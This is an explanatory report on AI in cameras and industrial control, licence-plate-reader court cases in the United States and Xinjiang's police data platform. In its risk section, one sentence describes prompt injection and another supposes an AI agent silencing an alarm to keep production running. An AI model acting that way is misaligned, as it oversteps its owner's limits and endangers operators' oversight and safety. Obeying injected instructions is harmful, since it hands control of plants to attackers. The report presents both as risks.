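# AI in cameras, chips, robots, factories and power plants: surveillance, control and how they might be governed

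## How sensors, controllers and AI fit together

Cameras record streets and vehicles, gauges measure the temperature and pressure inside boilers, and valves, motors and circuit breakers carry out commands from computers. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from office computing. AI now interprets what cameras and other sensors record, and in some plants and machines it helps choose the commands. The policy question is whether this gives a few governments, companies or AI systems too much information about people and too much control over things people depend on. A related question is what happens when such a system makes a mistake or an outsider takes it over.

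### From sensor to actuator

The basic unit of automation is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called a set point, and sends a command to an actuator, which turns it into a physical effect. The sensor then measures again.

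In a boiler that supplies steam to a factory, the controller might have a target pressure of 10 bar. If the sensor measures only 9.6, the controller calculates how much more heat the boiler needs and opens the fuel valve slightly. As new readings show the pressure rising, it eases the valve back. A cycle like this can take from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that a slower loop that tracks the factory's demand for steam sets the target for the pressure loop. Anyone who can change the target can control the boiler without going near the valve. For dangerous processes, engineers add a separate safety system that shuts off the burner when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the main controller commands.

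A street camera goes through the same steps, but the chain usually ends in a person. The camera turns light into an image, and software interprets the image as a white van with a certain number plate. A rule then determines whether the plate is on a list and warrants an alert. If it does, an officer stops the van. NIST counts such monitoring systems as operational technology, even though the sensor isn't wired to an actuator, because they are meant to prompt a response to what the sensor detects. Its example is a forced-door alarm that sends a guard to look. The owner can also automate the response, as at many car parks, where a camera reads the plate and the barrier rises. Both systems use the same camera and differ only in what the owner connects to its output.

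### Informational and operational power

Informational power is the ability to know where people are and what they do when they cannot know the same about you. A police force that can look up a car's movements over the past month has this power over the driver, who cannot look up theirs. Operational power is the ability to make physical systems run, stop or change, including systems that others own and depend on. Whoever runs a boiler has this power over the workshops that need its steam.

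Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, drew a similar distinction between two powers of states. They argued that a state with jurisdiction over the hubs of a global network, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks, can gather valuable information there (the "panopticon effect") or shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). The server through which a manufacturer maintains its buses or cameras can become a similar hub on a smaller scale.

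That is possible because neither power requires ownership. Remote access is a connection through which a maker or operator can read, update or command a device from afar. Technicians use it to diagnose and repair equipment without travelling to it. But if the connection carries data out, its holder can learn about the people who use the device, and if it carries commands or new software in, its holder has some control over what the device does. The bluntest use of that control is remote disabling, which means switching a device off or limiting it through the connection.

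In autumn 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, published a test of two electric buses, one from the Dutch firm VDL and one from the Chinese firm Yutong. According to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*, only the Chinese bus could receive software updates over the air. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its vehicles for updates and diagnostics, which someone could in theory exploit to influence the bus. The cameras on board had no internet connection, so they could not send out pictures. Yutong therefore had a possible route to operational power, but no informational power from the cameras.

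Accounts differ on how much control the finding gives the manufacturer. Fortune (2025) reported that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, and that Ruter would tighten its security requirements. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, says Yutong can disable them "at will", a stronger claim than Ruter's own "in theory". The commentary also says Ruter was confident it could delay signals to the bus and inspect incoming updates. The test established a capability, and its danger depends on who could compel or deceive the manufacturer and on how well the operator can intercept what the manufacturer sends to the buses.

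Owners can also design systems that separate monitoring from control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without leaving a standing connection back in. An outside analyst can then learn how the plant runs but has no way to command it.

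### What cheap interpretation changes

For decades, the limit on camera surveillance was the number of people available to watch, because video had become cheap to collect but was still expensive to analyse. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, observed that nobody ever watches the vast majority of stored video. The report cited advice from Justice Department experts that after 20 minutes in front of monitors, most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level.

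A rough calculation shows how many people it would take to watch a city's cameras without AI. Suppose the city has 100,000 cameras and one person can follow ten at once, which is a generous assumption. The city then needs 10,000 watching posts. Keeping one post staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the city needs 42,000 watchers, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

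AI companies would charge for the same job by the token, a small unit of text or image data. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models use about 100 tokens per second of video at low resolution, or 360,000 an hour. In late 2026 Google Cloud charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models, so an hour of video costs about 11 cents. The city's cameras produce 876 million hours of video a year, which would cost roughly $95 million. That is about $2,250 a year for each of the 42,000 watchers, a small fraction of what a guard earns in any rich country.

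The 11-cent figure is for the software's default rate of one frame per second, which can miss fast action. High resolution roughly triples the cost. The model's written output is charged separately, but a fifty-word note every minute would add only about a cent an hour. Google Cloud halves the price for work that can wait, and few operators would pay to have a large model interpret footage of an empty street when simple motion detection can pick out the moments worth sending. In a March 2025 article for the ACLU, Stanley had already put the price at roughly 10 cents an hour.

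Older video software recognised only the objects its developers had trained it to recognise. Newer vision-language models combine image recognition with a language model's general knowledge and accept instructions from operators in everyday words. Stanley's examples range from asking for a text message when the dog jumps on the couch to asking for an alert when a Black man enters the neighbourhood. Stanley also warned that the models of the time miscounted, misjudged the relative positions of objects and sometimes described things that were not there.

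Models have improved over several generations since then, but at this scale even a low error rate creates a lot of work. If each camera gives one false alarm a day and each alarm takes an employee five minutes to check, the checking alone would occupy about 1,460 full-time staff, which is still under 4 per cent of 42,000.

### Who or what decides

Automated control is old, but AI changes where its rules come from. In fixed automation, an engineer writes the rules, such as how far to open a valve when the pressure falls a given amount below its target. Another engineer can read and test them. For a learned controller, developers train a model on data from plant records or simulations. The model may find fuel settings that account for the weather, the load and the age of the burner together, but it is hard to tell why it produced a given setting.

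An AI agent has more freedom than either, because it starts from a goal and chooses its own steps. An agent given the goal of supplying steam at the lowest cost might look up the production schedule, lower the pressure target overnight and book a repair for the weekend.

CISA and its partners describe an industry that still uses AI mostly with caution. Predictive models typically run close to the machinery, where they spot anomalies or forecast maintenance, while large language models are typically used in the business offices. Some modern controllers do run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. But in late 2025 fixed logic still controlled most machinery, with learned models used mainly for advice.

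People can supervise any of these systems in two basic ways. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. For instance, when the camera software flags a face, an officer must agree before anyone stops the passer-by. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The boiler controller adjusts the valve all night, and the operator intervenes if the pressure goes out of range.

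CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But NIST notes that people often cannot match the speed and regularity a process demands. An operator cannot approve every movement of a fuel valve, for example. Human approval is probably most useful for slow decisions with large consequences, such as setting a new pressure target.

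Human approval also becomes a weaker check as the number of alerts grows. An officer with five minutes for each alert can examine the picture and look for a reason to doubt it, but an officer with five seconds will mostly just approve it.

### Why owners adopt these systems, and what could go wrong

These systems have real benefits, which explain their spread. A detective can search a week of footage from hundreds of cameras for one white van, and so solve crimes that would otherwise stay open for lack of staff. Machines can take over work beside furnaces and presses, and a model that detects a failing part early can prevent an accident. A controller that reduces fuel use, or moves demand to hours when power is cheap, lowers the energy bill. CISA lists efficiency, lower costs and better decisions among the benefits for infrastructure owners. Even Stanley, a critic of the technology, agrees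 that helping lifeguards watch a swimming pool is a good use of it. The gains vary widely from case to case, and vendors have a strong incentive to overstate them.

One worry is that whoever holds the system will abuse it. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay from July 2026, describes a man in Beijing who had lost his job and failed to repay his loans. The city's system recognised his face at an intersection, and a nearby billboard displayed his name, his identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. The essay argues more broadly that people who expect to be watched censor themselves, so surveillance also harms many people whom no official ever punishes. As historical evidence, it argues that same-sex relationships won acceptance partly because people could live in ways that the law of their time forbade. An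 owner or maker can also abuse operational power by cutting off a customer or a country to extract a concession. Some writers go further and argue that machines remove an old check on rulers, who have always needed many people to carry out their orders.

Outsiders can also hijack a system whose owner means no harm. South Korean police arrested four people in late 2025 over the hacking of 120,000 home security cameras and the use of the footage in sexually exploitative material, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). NIST describes how an intruder in a plant could alter commands or alarm thresholds, interfere with the safety system, or send operators false readings that hide the change. False readings especially undermine oversight by a human on the loop, because an operator who sees the expected 10 bar on the screen has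 no reason to step in. AI also makes systems vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process.

The remaining worry is that the AI itself errs or misbehaves, even with no attacker and a well-meaning owner. CISA's guidance describes model drift, the loss of accuracy when a plant's data no longer resemble the model's training data, which a change of boiler fuel could cause. False alarms cause needless shutdowns and distract operators from real alarms. Errors in camera systems can lead police to stop the wrong person. An AI agent may also reach its goal in a way its owner would have forbidden, such as by silencing an alarm that keeps interrupting production. The guidance advises owners to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment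 by hand, and without that skill the manual fallback is of little use.

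## Licence plate cameras in the United States: the Flock network and the courts

Many American police forces can look up where a car has been over the past month without asking a judge. They use automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that record the plate, place and time of every passing vehicle in a searchable database. The leading supplier is Flock Safety, a private company, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) counts over 120,000 Flock cameras across the country. The number of customers is less certain. Coin Center's *Flock is different* reports thousands of agencies, while Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety's License Plate Camera* cites an advocacy group's figure of more than 5,000 cities and towns.

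### How the network works

A typical camera sits on a pole beside the road and runs on solar power. It photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and identifies the make, model and other visible features. The system stores these with the time and place. According to Reason, an officer can then search for a plate number or a description, or for every vehicle that drove through an area at a given time.

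Flock Safety says in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* that its standard retention limit is 30 days and that each agency owns its data and sets its own policy. But the summary of a court brief in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes interconnected plate databases with inconsistent retention periods, so a driver can't easily know how long a given sighting will be stored.

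When two police forces share licence plate data, an officer in one town can search the other's cameras from the same screen as their own, without having to persuade a colleague there that the case deserves it. Across thousands of agencies, this sharing creates something close to a national tracking system, although each city bought only a few dozen or a few hundred cameras.

A commuter who passes two cameras on the way to work and the same two on the way home generates four records a day, or about 120 in 30 days if she drives every day. Each record shows only a car on a public road, but together they show when she leaves home, which evenings she comes back late and which days she stays in. They would also show if she left her usual route one afternoon and passed a camera beside a clinic. A profile of a person's routines assembled from many separate observations is called a pattern of life.

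The example is close to a real case. Courthouse News reported that Flock's cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, captured resident Lee Schmidt's car 475 times in four months of 2025. That is an average of just under 120 records every 30 days.

AI lets police search for a car without knowing its plate number. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes a series of robberies around Cleveland, Ohio. Surveillance footage gave police the make, model and colour of the robber's car, but not its plate. They searched two databases, Flock and a rival called ELSAG, and learned that a car belonging to Lawrence Sturdivant had passed near the robbery sites. Without software that recognises vehicles, someone would have had to watch the footage from every nearby camera.

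This kind of search works best when police can compare several crimes. Forty cars of the right model might pass near one robbery, but very few of them will also turn up near the second and the third. With a single crime, police can't narrow the list this way, and if twelve matching cars pass the scene in the hour, at least eleven of the drivers are innocent.

In a case R Street describes, a Dodge Durango travelling at over 100 miles per hour hit two vehicles on a Florida motorway in October 2025, killing three people, and its driver fled. Investigators searched Flock and found a black Durango nearby that belonged to Lindsey Isaacs, aged 23. Prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, and she spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged. Prosecutors dropped the charges and later charged another woman. R Street blames the investigators for trusting the computer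 over their own common sense. That is fair, but a search that returns a name within minutes makes this mistake easier.

### The stop of Melisa Kyle

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, was watching highway traffic from his parked car when a Mazda SUV with California plates passed him. According to *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance* (Constantin, 2026), the judge later found that the plates were his only reason for following it. He also looked the car up in Flock, entering "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reason for the search. Reason magazine points out that he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate.

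The search gave him more than 50 records from several states, covering about a month. They showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the California-Arizona border and back towards Missouri. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes the car as a rental, so some of the records may show earlier customers' trips, unless the driver, Melisa Kyle, had kept it for the whole month.

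Accounts differ on why Alaniz pulled Kyle over. Constantin says it was for following another car too closely, and reports that the judge found the stop lawful. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, and TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* say it was for changing lanes without signalling. Neither offence would explain why a deputy needed a month of the car's travel history.

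Alaniz gave Kyle a warning and then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. When she refused to let him search the car, he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers then found about 91 pounds (41 kilograms) of methamphetamine, and prosecutors charged her with possessing it with intent to distribute.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, of the federal district court in northern Oklahoma, barred prosecutors from using any evidence gathered after the Flock search began. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, explain that she ruled on two grounds, that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop and that his database searches were unconstitutional. If prosecutors appeal, a higher court might therefore uphold the result because of the prolonged stop, without deciding whether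 the database searches were constitutional.

### A beeper in 1983 and a phone in 2018

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If a police method counts as a search, officers generally need a warrant, which a judge will issue only on probable cause to suspect a crime. Much of the litigation over plate readers is therefore about whether looking up a car's history is a search. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a lookup is a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

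In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and used it to follow one car journey. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because drivers on public roads show their movements to anyone who looks. It left open whether different principles would apply if "dragnet type" surveillance ever became possible.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained a phone company's records of which masts a suspect's phone had used. The records contained 12,898 location points covering 127 days. The Court held that this was a search even though the suspect had spent much of that time in public. It also declined to apply the usual rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. In June 2026, the Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie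 v. United States* to the location history that Google collects from phones.

Hill had to choose which of these a plate reader resembles more. She distinguished the beeper because it followed one vehicle that police had already picked out, whereas Flock, which she called "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", records every car and lets an officer choose a suspect afterwards. She pointed out that phones also travel through public places in plain view, and that this did not justify the searches in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. She also reasoned that a friend might well mention seeing you drive past the shop last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a log of their car's movements over the past 30 days, with photographs, and share it with police across the country.

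Hill conceded that plate records are less precise and less complete than phone records. She also acknowledged that nearly every court to consider the question had disagreed with her, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma.

### The courts that went the other way

The most detailed contrary decision comes from Norfolk, which has 176 Flock cameras. Schmidt and another resident, Crystal Arrington, whose car the cameras captured 325 times in the same four months, sued the city in October 2024 with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In an early ruling that favoured them, the court said a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy (Institute for Justice, 2025).

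In January 2026, however, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city without a trial in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The opinion notes that the federal government had filed a statement supporting Norfolk. The judge reasoned that the cameras did not "blanket" the city as phone masts do and could not track the whole of a person's movements. But the ruling leaves room for a different answer later. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler (2026), an expert witness for the residents, quotes the judge's warning that such surveillance "could become too intrusive".

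The number of records does not explain why the two courts disagreed:

| Person | Location records | Period | Records per day (approx.) | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 12,898 | 127 days | 101 | Yes |
| Schmidt | 475 | four months | 4 | No |
| Arrington | 325 | four months | 3 | No |
| Kyle | more than 50 | about a month | 2 | Yes |

Kyle's record was thinner than either Norfolk resident's. The judges differed because the Norfolk court asked how much of a person's life one city's cameras could reconstruct, while Hill considered what a single query could collect from several states and how little reason the deputy had needed to run it. Her account better fits how police use a shared network. But the Norfolk court stayed closer to existing precedent, since the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* expressly declined to address public cameras.

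In a lecture described in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that a coverage test tied to the number of cameras would also encourage police to stay just under the limit. A rule against combining records from different cameras would be hard to apply. Kerr concludes that the only coherent options are for courts to apply Fourth Amendment scrutiny to all of these searches on public roads or to none of them.

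So far, most judges have rejected challenges to the cameras and their use by police. A federal court in northern Illinois rejected a challenge to the state police's cameras. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but let prosecutors use the evidence. A federal judge in California ruled in September 2026 that querying Flock is not a search, and the day after Hill's decision another California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, considered Hill's reasoning and found it unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

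In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) reads the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. That probably overstates how far the courts have gone, though they may yet reach that conclusion. Many of the contrary rulings predate *Chatrie*, and the regional federal appeals courts have not yet said how that decision applies to cars. The Norfolk residents' lawyers took their case to the Fourth Circuit in April in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). Similar appeals are pending in the Fifth and Seventh Circuits, and Sturdivant's is in the Sixth. His may be the closest to *Chatrie*, because in both cases police started from a place and a time and asked who had been there.

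Hill's decision does not bind other courts. A week later, the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal. Flock told Smalley that the decision went against the overwhelming weight of legal authority, and the company expects a higher court to overturn it.

Flock's legal position is that its cameras observe vehicles, not people, and that governments issue plates so that others can read them. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* adds that a phone tracks its owner continuously, even inside the home. That difference is real, since a roadside camera can't show which room someone is in. The distinction between vehicles and people is weaker, because registration records connect most plates to a name, and Alaniz used the car's history to question the person driving it.

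### Misuse and crimes solved

Schwartz and Cao (2026), in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, list searches in which officers profiled Romani people, monitored protesters, investigated an abortion and looked for immigrants to deport. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants cities to shut the cameras down, but critics elsewhere describe similar problems. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that a Kansas police chief used the system to stalk an ex-girlfriend, and that police held a driver at gunpoint because a reader had misread her plate. TechSpot reports that dozens of officers have been caught using plate readers for stalking.

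Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of misuse from these cases. They involve a few dozen officers, a small number among thousands of agencies, but that count is a minimum. An officer who looks up a former partner and types "investigation" as the reason leaves a log entry much like those from thousands of legitimate searches.

Immigration searches differ from a police chief's stalking, which breaks rules that every force accepts, because an officer who helps find someone for deportation may be doing what a supervisor wants. The conflict is with the city that paid for the cameras, which may have bought them to find stolen cars and may have promised residents that immigration officers would not use them. According to the Reason Foundation, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, gained informal access to camera networks despite state laws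 that forbid it. An agent without an account can ask any willing local officer to run the search.

Flock responds to such concerns by saying that audit trails record searches and that local agencies set the policy. But those agencies sometimes rely on the company to explain its own system. For *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*, Falayi (2026) obtained an exchange that began when a resident asked the police chief at the College of William & Mary how the college's data was shared. The chief passed the question to Flock. A Flock vice president sent back scripted questions and answers, including a denial that anyone had breached the company's platform, and suggested forwarding the email unchanged. The reply did not directly address how the data was shared. The college called the exchange standard and said it relied on Flock for technical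 expertise.

The cameras do help solve crimes. The Cleveland search led police to a robbery suspect, and the Tulsa search led to 91 pounds of methamphetamine, though a jury may never hear about it. It is much harder to say how often police needed the cameras to solve a case. Tokson notes that defenders cite studies suggesting that plate readers reduce car thefts and help solve other crimes, but the link for the second claim leads to a police trade site's collection of seven solved cases. Those cases show that the cameras can help, but not how many of them detectives would have solved anyway, or how many searches led nowhere. A convincing study would compare similar districts with and without cameras, and count the innocent people stopped as well as the cases closed.

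Evidence about the cameras should also distinguish between sending alerts and storing travel records. To find a stolen car, the system only has to compare each passing plate with a list and send an alert if it matches, so it can then discard all the other plates. Reconstructing a month of someone's travel requires keeping every plate. Evidence that alerts recover stolen cars is therefore a weak argument for storing records of everyone else's movements.

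### Warrants, deletion, audits and bans

A warrant requirement would have stopped Alaniz, because a California plate is not evidence of a crime. The Cleveland detectives, who had a known series of robberies and a description of the car, could still have asked a judge to approve a search limited to that description and to the times and places of the robberies. The requirement would mainly hinder the early stages of investigations, when police have a hunch and hope to find evidence in the database. Experts told Smalley that the technology would be significantly less valuable to police if they needed warrants for long histories. Hill's ruling is an exception for now, and the appeals courts will probably decide whether it applies more widely. In Congress, Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require warrants nationwide.

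Shorter retention limits tracking without requiring anyone to judge an officer's motives. A seven-day limit would cut the commuter's 120 records to 28, and a one-day limit would cut them to four. Alaniz would have seen only the end of Kyle's trip. However, police would lose evidence of crimes that victims report late. Deletion also has to cover every copy, including those on the cameras themselves. TechSpot has reported that hackers who stole a single Flock camera found 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images on it. Flock's standard limit is still 30 days, but the courts may push the company to shorten it. MacLean and Zwillinger advise suppliers to document their retention periods, because judges may take them into account.

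Limits on sharing would have restricted Alaniz to nearby cameras and hidden most of the journey to California. They are also the most direct protection for a city that does not want its cameras used for immigration enforcement. But a permitted user can pass results to someone the law excludes, as happened with ICE's informal access. California already has a law on sharing plate data, and drivers have accused Flock of violating it in a proposed class action. That case has grown into a consolidated lawsuit in federal court, where Flock has faced 23 suits.

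Audit logs did not stop Alaniz, but they helped Hill judge him, because the two reasons he typed became part of the case against the search. A log is useful only if someone independent reads it and can punish officers who give bad reasons. A stricter system could refuse any search without a case number, and an outside auditor could check a random sample of searches each month. Flock already provides audit trails, but an auditor has little to check as long as officers can enter a single vague word as their reason.

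Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, and in October 2026 news reports collected by the Institute for Justice included Alexandria's decision to leave Flock's programme. Eighty is under 2 per cent of the advocacy group's figure of 5,000 cities and towns. Leaving removes a city's own cameras, but its residents still drive past those of its neighbours. A customer may also be unable to stop the cameras recording, even if it owns the data. When Elgin Community College in Illinois tried to cancel its contract, Reason reported, Flock refused. The college tied rubbish bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians cut them down.

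State laws could combine several of these measures and, unlike a city's decision, would apply to every local police force in the state. Kentucky's new plate camera law took effect in the summer of 2026. Brown and Canon (2026), in *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance*, argue that the law already appears inconsistent with the Constitution after *Chatrie* and that police should have to get a warrant.

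The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the Ban Flock Act, which Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in autumn 2026. According to TechSpot, it would bar federal agencies from using plate readers and cut off federal funding for them. Immigration officers could no longer use the network directly. Despite the bill's name, a city that pays for its cameras with local taxes could keep them, as could a sheriff's office like Tulsa County's.

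## Xinjiang: a police platform that combines many sources of data

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, built a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which collected data on the whole population and sent officers the names of people to investigate. The deputy in Oklahoma, by contrast, had to look up a car before he could see where it had been. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Since late 2016 the government has detained them in large numbers, in what it calls a campaign against violent terrorism.

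The most detailed account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that gave officials the platform's instructions, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The code contained the forms officers had to fill in and the reasons the platform could send them to someone's home. But Human Rights Watch had no password, so it never saw the central system or any real person's record. The copy dates from November 2017, early in the campaign.

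### What the platform collected

The platform drew much of its data from sensors, including street cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that log the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints had "data doors". People walking through them knew they were showing an identity card or their face, but not that the door was also reading their phone's codes. At petrol stations, drivers had to swipe their identity cards while a camera read the number plate, so the platform could compare the buyer with the car's registered owner. It also used records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

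Officials gathered the rest by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government offices and state companies to visit homes regularly. The app prompted officials to record details as small as a person's height and blood type. A menu listed 36 types of person marked for special attention, including unofficial imams, people back from abroad, people who had stopped using a smartphone and people who seldom used their front door. Another list named 51 internet tools treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

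The platform linked all this to each person's national identity number. An electricity company knows when a household has used more power than usual, and a petrol station knows when someone has filled up a borrowed car, but neither would normally tell the police. Once both facts are in the same file as a record of a phone call from Turkey, an official can use them together as a reason to suspect someone.

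According to Human Rights Watch, much of the software that raised alerts seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating a driver who was not the car's registered owner. Facial recognition helped to identify people at checkpoints, but outsiders do not know whether the central system also used more advanced algorithms to predict who was dangerous. Unusual electricity use triggered an alert with the dates and the meter reading. An officer then visited the household and chose an explanation from a menu, which included new appliances, renovation and "no explanation". The officer also decided whether the police should investigate further.

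Simple rules can still put many people under suspicion, especially when they extend to relatives. The app prompted officers to investigate people merely because a relative had a new phone number or had gone abroad and not returned. If the rules flag one person in a hundred, and each has five relatives who also come under suspicion, up to six people in a hundred become suspects, or 780,000 in a population of 13 million.

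### From a flag to a detention

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an alert to officials, who decided what to do with the person. A secret report from June 2017, leaked in 2019, gives the results for one week in southern Xinjiang. The report, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin*, says the platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, detained 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as temporarily impossible to detain.

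| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% |

The prefectures' figures for people flagged add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is probably wrong, but the differences between prefectures are far larger. A flagged person in Hotan was more than twice as likely to be sent to a camp as one in Kizilsu. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in the two places, but it is at least as likely that local officials used their discretion differently. The bulletin told them to choose a measure according to how many warning tags a person had and how serious the tags were. It also told them to send police, visiting cadres and groups of ten neighbouring households to investigate, and to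 enter anyone they found unreliable into the platform, where their suspicions became data for later alerts.

In 2019 an official who had worked with the platform described the process to Human Rights Watch, which published the account in *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020). At first, officials arrested people who spread terrorist videos or had taken part in riots. Then every locality received a quota, and officials began to arrest drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later, exhausted by the number of checks, they started clearing people just as carelessly. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in the fields and, when he said yes, fill in the form and leave.

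Human approval is a safeguard only if the person approving can safely refuse. In Xinjiang, there was formally a human in the loop, but this did not protect people because officials had quotas to meet. The app also scored officials on their performance, and during the campaign the authorities detained some officials they suspected of disloyalty.

The platform also restricted people outside the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had been out of a police detention centre and moving around freely for a week when an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at an American university, set off the same kind of alarm in 2019 when she scanned her identity card. She then remembered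 that she should have said she had forgotten the card and acted like a wealthy student from China's Han majority. This was the easiest way past the checkpoints, and it relied on the guards' prejudice.

The camps and the quotas were political decisions, and the government could have filled the camps from paper lists. The platform probably made the selection faster and extended it to people whom no neighbour would have thought to report. Under Mao, the Chinese state confined people to their registered districts without computers. Human Rights Watch argues that the new technology made a similar degree of control compatible with a modern economy, because the police could stop selected people while most workers travelled to their jobs.

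### How many people, and why

In 2019, Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. *About the China Cables investigation*, from ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the leaked bulletin, says a UN committee had heard credible reports of the same number. LiCAS.news' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang's Muslims* gives a figure of up to 1.8 million since early 2017, which is associated with the researcher Adrian Zenz. One million is about 8 per cent of the region's Turkic Muslims, and 1.8 million is about 14 per cent. The lower figure counts people in the camps at one time and the higher figure counts everyone who passed through, so both could be right.

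The Chinese government has never published a count of detainees, so outsiders have to extrapolate from leaked documents and interviews. At the bulletin's rate of 15,683 people a week, the camps would have taken in a million in about 15 months. That week may not have been typical, but this rough check suggests that a million is at least plausible.

The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, and Xinjiang has suffered attacks, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in five years. It describes the camps as vocational schools that people could leave at any time, and says they closed in 2019. ICIJ reported that the government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". China said a critical assessment published by the UN human rights office in 2022 "distorts China's laws and policies",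 according to WorldECR (2022), a trade publication on export controls.

That assessment, by OHCHR (2022), contradicts the description of the camps as schools. None of the former detainees its staff interviewed could leave or see a lawyer, and they generally spent two to 18 months inside. Officials had told some of them that a quota had to be filled, which supports the account Human Rights Watch received.

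The reasons for detention also fit poorly with counter-terrorism. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10 per cent, and did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. Four in five of this group were only related to someone under suspicion. Officials accused the rest, about 2 per cent of the whole list, of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it. Detaining so many people may well prevent some attacks, but that does not support the government's claim that the campaign is precise.

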